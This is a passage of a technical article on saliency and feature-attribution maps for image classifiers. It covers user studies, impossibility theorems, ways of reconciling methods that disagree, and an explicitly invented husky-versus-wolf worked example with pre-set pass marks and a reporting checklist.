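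People's impressions are not a reliable substitute either. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Users of an imperfect map may therefore not notice that it isn't helping them.

### How far the negative results reach

These studies may underestimate what maps can do, because many of the tasks gave maps little chance to help. People don't need a heatmap to recognise an everyday object, and a heatmap can't tell a novice how two dog breeds differ. Müller points to research on visual inspection, such as baggage screening, in which correctly placed highlights have consistently helped people find targets. Her review had to exclude similar studies of attribution maps because they didn't separate the benefit of the maps from the benefit of the AI's answer. But a null result is still correct for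 a hospital that wants to use maps for a task they can't inform.

At least 62 per cent of the studies in the review used lay people, while 9 per cent used experts in the subject of the images and 6 per cent used AI experts. Maps rarely improved the accuracy of medical experts, which is some evidence against the idea that experts get more from a map because they recognise what lies in the highlighted area. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent, and the six who used nearest images averaged 76.7 per cent. But these groups are tiny, and no researchers were tested without an explanation for comparison.

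Small samples are a problem in the larger studies too. Only 53 per cent of the studies in the review reported any statistical analysis. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues had about 32 people per group, with a standard deviation of about 8 points between people. The difference between Grad-CAM and no map was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the data are consistent with a benefit of 3 points. A study with the same spread would need about 63 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true benefit of 4 points.

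## What to do when methods still disagree

Sometimes maps explain the same score, come from enough samples and pass all the tests described so far, yet still rank the features differently. Two theoretical results explain why further testing can't always show which map is better, and what a reader can do instead.

### Fitting a line to a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the network around the input. The attributions are the coefficients of that model. The methods differ in which altered inputs they fit, and in whether they match the network's outputs or its slopes:

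| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus normal noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise | The input plus normal noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient×Input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
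| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Drops in output |
| LIME | Random groups of features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random groups of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

No straight line fits a bent function everywhere. For ReLU(x) with inputs between −4 and 4, the line y = x fits perfectly around x = 3 but is off by 4 at −4. The line with the smallest maximum error is y = x/2 + 1, which is off by 1 at −4, 0 and 4. So any line a method returns is off by at least 1 for some input.

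Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem that holds for any model and any class of simple explanations. Let d be the worst error of the best simple explanation over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. So looking for the best map makes sense only if we specify which changes to the input it should describe.

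They illustrated this with a small network that used tanh units, not ReLUs, to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. When they set the features each method ranked lowest to zero, the prediction changed least for occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, as it should if those features are unimportant. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

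Their advice on choosing a method is less convincing. They want a method to recover the weights of a linear model, so for continuous features they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. This suits readers who want to know about sensitivity, but the investor who wanted to know where the capital came from needed weight times value. The advice also doesn't cover DeepLIFT, LRP or Grad-CAM, which fall outside the framework.

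### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that are both complete and linear. Here, a method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

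The theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's attribution to work out how the score behaves when that feature changes within some range around its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline includes values outside that range.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

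Suppose we use attributions to test whether raising a feature raises the score. The test has one success rate on networks where the answer is yes and another on networks where it is no. Guessing gives rates that sum to 1, whether we toss a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or always answer yes (1 and 0). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the worst-case rates of any test based on a complete and linear method can't sum to more than 1 either, so no such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

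Four small networks, each with one input feature, show why. The input is 3, the baseline is 0, and the question is about input values between 2.5 and 3.5. Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to equal the score at 3 minus the score at 0.

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 3 | Attribution | Gradient at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
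| ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 + ReLU(x − 2) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The top two networks have the same attribution, although raising x raises the score of one and lowers the score of the other. In the third, x has an attribution of zero, but the score changes steeply with x. The last network equals ReLU(x) for every input above 2, yet its attribution is 1 instead of 3. With a single feature, occlusion gives the same numbers, even though it is not complete in general, so it is no better a guide to the effect of small changes.

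Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement unavoidable. The theorem is narrower than that. It leaves these uses open:

- Dividing up the change in score since the baseline. All four attributions in the table are correct for that purpose.
- Predicting very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can do this perfectly if the changes are small enough.
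- Explaining models known to be simple, such as linear ones.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so a complete method could still do well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small ReLU networks on five tables and convolutional networks on three sets of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions showed which direction the effect went and whether it was sizeable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images. However, the image tests used single pixels, and people who read heatmaps usually care about larger areas.

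*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly argues that a single explanation of a complex model carries no information about the decision function unless we also know that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. In a small ReLU network, we can calculate where the explanation is stable. For f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (4, 1), the gradient is (1, 3) and the nearest edge of the linear region is 2.12 away, so the gradient gives the exact effect of any change smaller than that. In a deep image classifier, this distance is usually tiny, so the gradient is guaranteed to be exact only for very small changes.

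Both theorems support using only the method whose quantity matches the question. This takes no extra work and resolves many of the disagreements on tabular data. It is not enough if two methods match the question equally well, or if the answer depends on how a method divides a joint effect among features.

### Merging features that interact

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) study methods including occlusion, SHAP, LIME, RISE and Integrated Gradients, applied to groups of features such as patches of pixels. They prove that interactions between groups cause both the methods and the faithfulness scores to disagree. Without these interactions, a single explanation is best by every faithfulness score. They therefore look for groups that keep interacting features together.

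The same two-input network shows the effect. At (4, 1), with zero as the baseline, these are the attributions before and after merging x₁ and x₂:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 3 | 5 |

For the first two methods, the pair's attribution is the sum of the two features' attributions. Occlusion sets both features to zero together, which lowers the score from 5 to 0. To look for interactions in a real network, one can remove two patches separately and then together, and compare the joint drop in score with the sum of the separate drops.

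When the pair is the whole input, merging makes the methods agree only because the total is fixed. Merging is more useful when other features remain. Suppose the score also includes ReLU(x₃), and x₃ = 2. Integrated Gradients ranks x₃ last, giving it 2 and the other two features 2.4 and 2.6. The Shapley values are 3.5, 1.5 and 2, so x₃ ranks ahead of x₂. After merging x₁ and x₂, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT and occlusion all give 5 to the pair and 2 to x₃, so the pair ranks above x₃ whichever of the four is used.

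Merging doesn't remove every disagreement. Gradient×Input still gives the pair 7 instead of 5. The result also still depends on the baseline. A group's attribution doesn't show what happens inside the group, as Laberge and Ahmad note in their conference slides. If most of an image ends up in one group, the methods agree but the map is useless.

Grouping features can also make explanations more stable. In an experiment in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021), explanations of single features differed between similar models by about 1 to 10 times as much as the models themselves did. Explanations of groups of features that depend on each other differed by only about half as much as the models. But the choice of groups can also be unstable. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes an automatic grouping method whose groups varied widely when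 it accounted for correlations in the data and its threshold was set in the usual way.

Instead of merging features, one can restrict the comparison to a part of the input space with few interactions, as *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) does. In the two-input network, (3, 0.5) lies in the same linear region as (4, 1). With (3, 0.5) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values and occlusion all give (1, 1.5). This keeps the features separate, but the attributions only explain why the score differs from that of a similar input.

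*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to another cause of disagreement, how methods treat features that depend on each other. Suppose two columns of a table are always equal and average zero, and the network uses only the first. At (1, 1), a Shapley method that replaces each column independently gives attributions of (1, 0). One that fills in a missing column from the other gives (0.5, 0.5), because either column is enough to determine the score. The first result describes the network, while the second describes the information in the data, so merging the two columns is often clearest.

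### Averaging maps

Averaging several maps produces a single map without requiring anyone to choose among them. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) proposes AGREE, an average that gives more weight to maps that stay stable across realistic variations of the input. On the Infidelity metric, the weighted average and the plain average consistently beat the median and the single most stable map. The two averages performed similarly when the methods were equally stable. Pirie doesn't report figures for these comparisons, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

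Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, give numbers. They combined ten methods by averaging the maps or by treating each map as a ballot that ranks the patches. They then hid the 20 highest-ranked patches behind the dataset's average colour and measured how well the classifier still did. These are some of the results for ResNet-18, where lower is better:

| Map | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: predictions | Skin images: accuracy | Skin images: predictions |
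|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single map | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Vote by all ten methods | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Vote after filtering | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The "predictions" columns are based on how often the classifier's answer changed, whether or not that answer was right. The votes use reciprocal rank fusion, which favours patches near the top of several rankings. The filter keeps just enough of the top methods that their rankings scatter around the consensus the way the voting rule assumes.

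The plain average did worse than the best single map on all four measures. The filtered vote did better than the best single map on three, but on ImageNet the best single map changed more predictions. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the methods before keeping the top ones. If they ranked them by similar masking scores, part of the gain may come from leaving out weak maps.

Averaging maps reduces errors that differ between them but keeps errors they share. In the earlier heart attack example, Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave the second symptom, x₂, a score of zero, while occlusion gave it −0.9. The five scores have a mean of −0.18 and a median of 0, so neither matches the effect of removing x₂, which only occlusion got right.

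Adding more methods of the same kind makes this worse. The ten methods of Xu and colleagues include Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, which share a backward rule that loses information about the class. Weighting the methods by stability doesn't help either, since a map that barely depends on the network can be very stable.

An average of maps that measure different quantities is hard to interpret, even when each map is correct. At (4, 1), the average of the gradient (1, 3) and the occlusion map (5, 3) is (3, 3). This suggests that the two features matter equally, but the second has the larger local effect, and removing the first changes the output more.

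Averaging makes sense for repeated estimates of one quantity, such as runs with different random seeds or plausible baselines. It can also combine several networks if the question is about the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and proposes averaging over an ensemble of models as one way to avoid the problem. The proof relies on the fact that similarly good models can rank such features differently.

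### Testing the claim without a map

If the claim is specific enough, a map may be unnecessary. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark can add it to some images, remove it from others and record the change in score. This doesn't require dividing the score among pixels, so the choice of attribution method can't affect the result.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough direct queries can reliably show whether changing certain pixels affects the model's output, provided the score has a known maximum slope. In their example, the watermark covers 10 pixels and the slope is at most 1. If changing those pixels by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent, about 20,000 runs of the model will detect this more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed to cover every possible combination of changes grows exponentially with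 the number of pixels. Testing one planned change, such as deleting the watermark, takes only two runs per image.

A direct test needs a realistic replacement and a suspicion to start from, which a map can supply.

### One decision from start to finish

The following case and its numbers are invented. A fixed camera in a nature reserve photographs a husky in the snow, and a ResNet-50 labels it "wolf". A reviewer wants to know which parts of the picture led to the mistake.

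The reviewer divides the picture into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The score, which is the logit for "wolf" minus the logit for "husky", is 4.0. The reviewer needs to support the claim that replacing the five highest-ranked patches with the same places in an empty, snow-free picture lowers the score by at least half. Because the camera doesn't move, earlier pictures provide realistic replacements.

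The claim is about removal, so the reviewer accepts occlusion and Shapley values for patches, both with an empty picture as the replacement. The reviewer also accepts Integrated Gradients with that picture as its baseline, because it divides up the same total as the Shapley values with less computation. The reviewer leaves out the gradient and SmoothGrad because they describe small changes, Gradient×Input and LRP-ε because they have no setting for the empty picture, and LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 because it barely distinguishes between classes.

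**The pass marks.** There are plenty of tests to choose from. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. With so many available, someone who chooses the tests after seeing the maps can probably find one that favours the map they like. The reviewer therefore writes down the tests and pass marks first:

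| Test | Pass mark | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: top-five patches shared by maps made with two different empty pictures | At least 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Stability: copies with camera noise, out of 50, that keep at least four of the top five | At least 45 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Dependence on the weights: size of the rank correlation with the map of a fully randomised network | At most 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
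| Dependence on the class: top-five patches shared with the map for two unrelated classes | At most 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Removal: fall in score when a third empty picture replaces the top five | At least 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Chance levels help set the thresholds. Two random sets of five patches share 0.5 patches on average, so sharing four is strong agreement. Unrelated rankings of 49 patches have a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 about 95 per cent of the time. For the removal test, the reviewer also requires a larger fall than 95 per cent of random sets of five patches produce. Occlusion and Shapley values both meet this requirement.

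Integrated Gradients fails three tests. One possible reason is that its path runs through faint images of huskies, which the network wasn't trained on. Occlusion and Shapley values pass every test and share four of their top five patches, the same number shared by two occlusion maps made with different baseline images. The reviewer had decided in advance to report the passing method that needs the least computation, which is occlusion. The larger drop for Shapley values doesn't change that choice, because both methods exceed the threshold.

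The five patches all show snow beside the animal. Replacing them lowers the score from 4.0 to 1.4, so the claim holds for this picture. But the score is still positive, so the network would still classify the picture as a wolf, and the snow in those patches isn't the whole explanation. To find out whether the network generally confuses snow with wolves, the reviewer should add and remove snow in many other pictures of huskies.

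**When to report no map.** If instead the occlusion maps from the two empty pictures had shared only one patch, and replacing the top five patches from the Shapley map had lowered the score by only 1.2, no method would have passed. The reviewer should then not publish a heatmap, because relaxing the marks, averaging the failed maps or trying more methods until one passes would make the tests meaningless.

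Methods that disagree about individual patches may still agree about larger regions, such as the animal and the background. Suppose replacing the whole background lowers the score by 3.1, replacing the animal lowers it by 0.7, and replacing both lowers it by 3.8. The separate effects add up to the combined one, so there is no sign of interaction, and occlusion and Shapley values give the same division. If the result holds with the other empty pictures, the reviewer can report that the background accounts for most of the score without claiming that any particular patch matters. If the result changes with the choice of empty picture, the reviewer can only report that the tests didn't identify what caused the mistake.

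### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, based on the principle that a heatmap should come with a statement of the assumptions behind it. They organise the methods around five choices, which the reviewer could record like this:

| Choice | What it determines | Entry for the husky picture |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | The patch shows the same place in an empty picture |
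| Reference | What the input is compared with | The empty picture, identified by its file name |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | None for occlusion (a straight line for Integrated Gradients) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | 49 copies, each with one patch replaced |
| Conservation rule | What a backward pass shares out | None, because occlusion has no backward pass |

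Those entries explain how the reviewer computed the map. Someone who has to decide whether to rely on it also needs the following:

- The claim, in a form that a test could contradict, and the score it refers to.
- Every method the reviewer tried, including those that failed, with the pass marks and the date when the reviewer set them.
- Any merging or averaging, with the separate maps in an appendix. A reader can't recover a disagreement from an average.
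- The range over which the claim holds. Here that is one picture, one network and replacement by snow-free ground.
- The result of the direct test, in the units of the score. "Replacing the marked area lowers the score from 4.0 to 1.4" is easier to check than a red patch.
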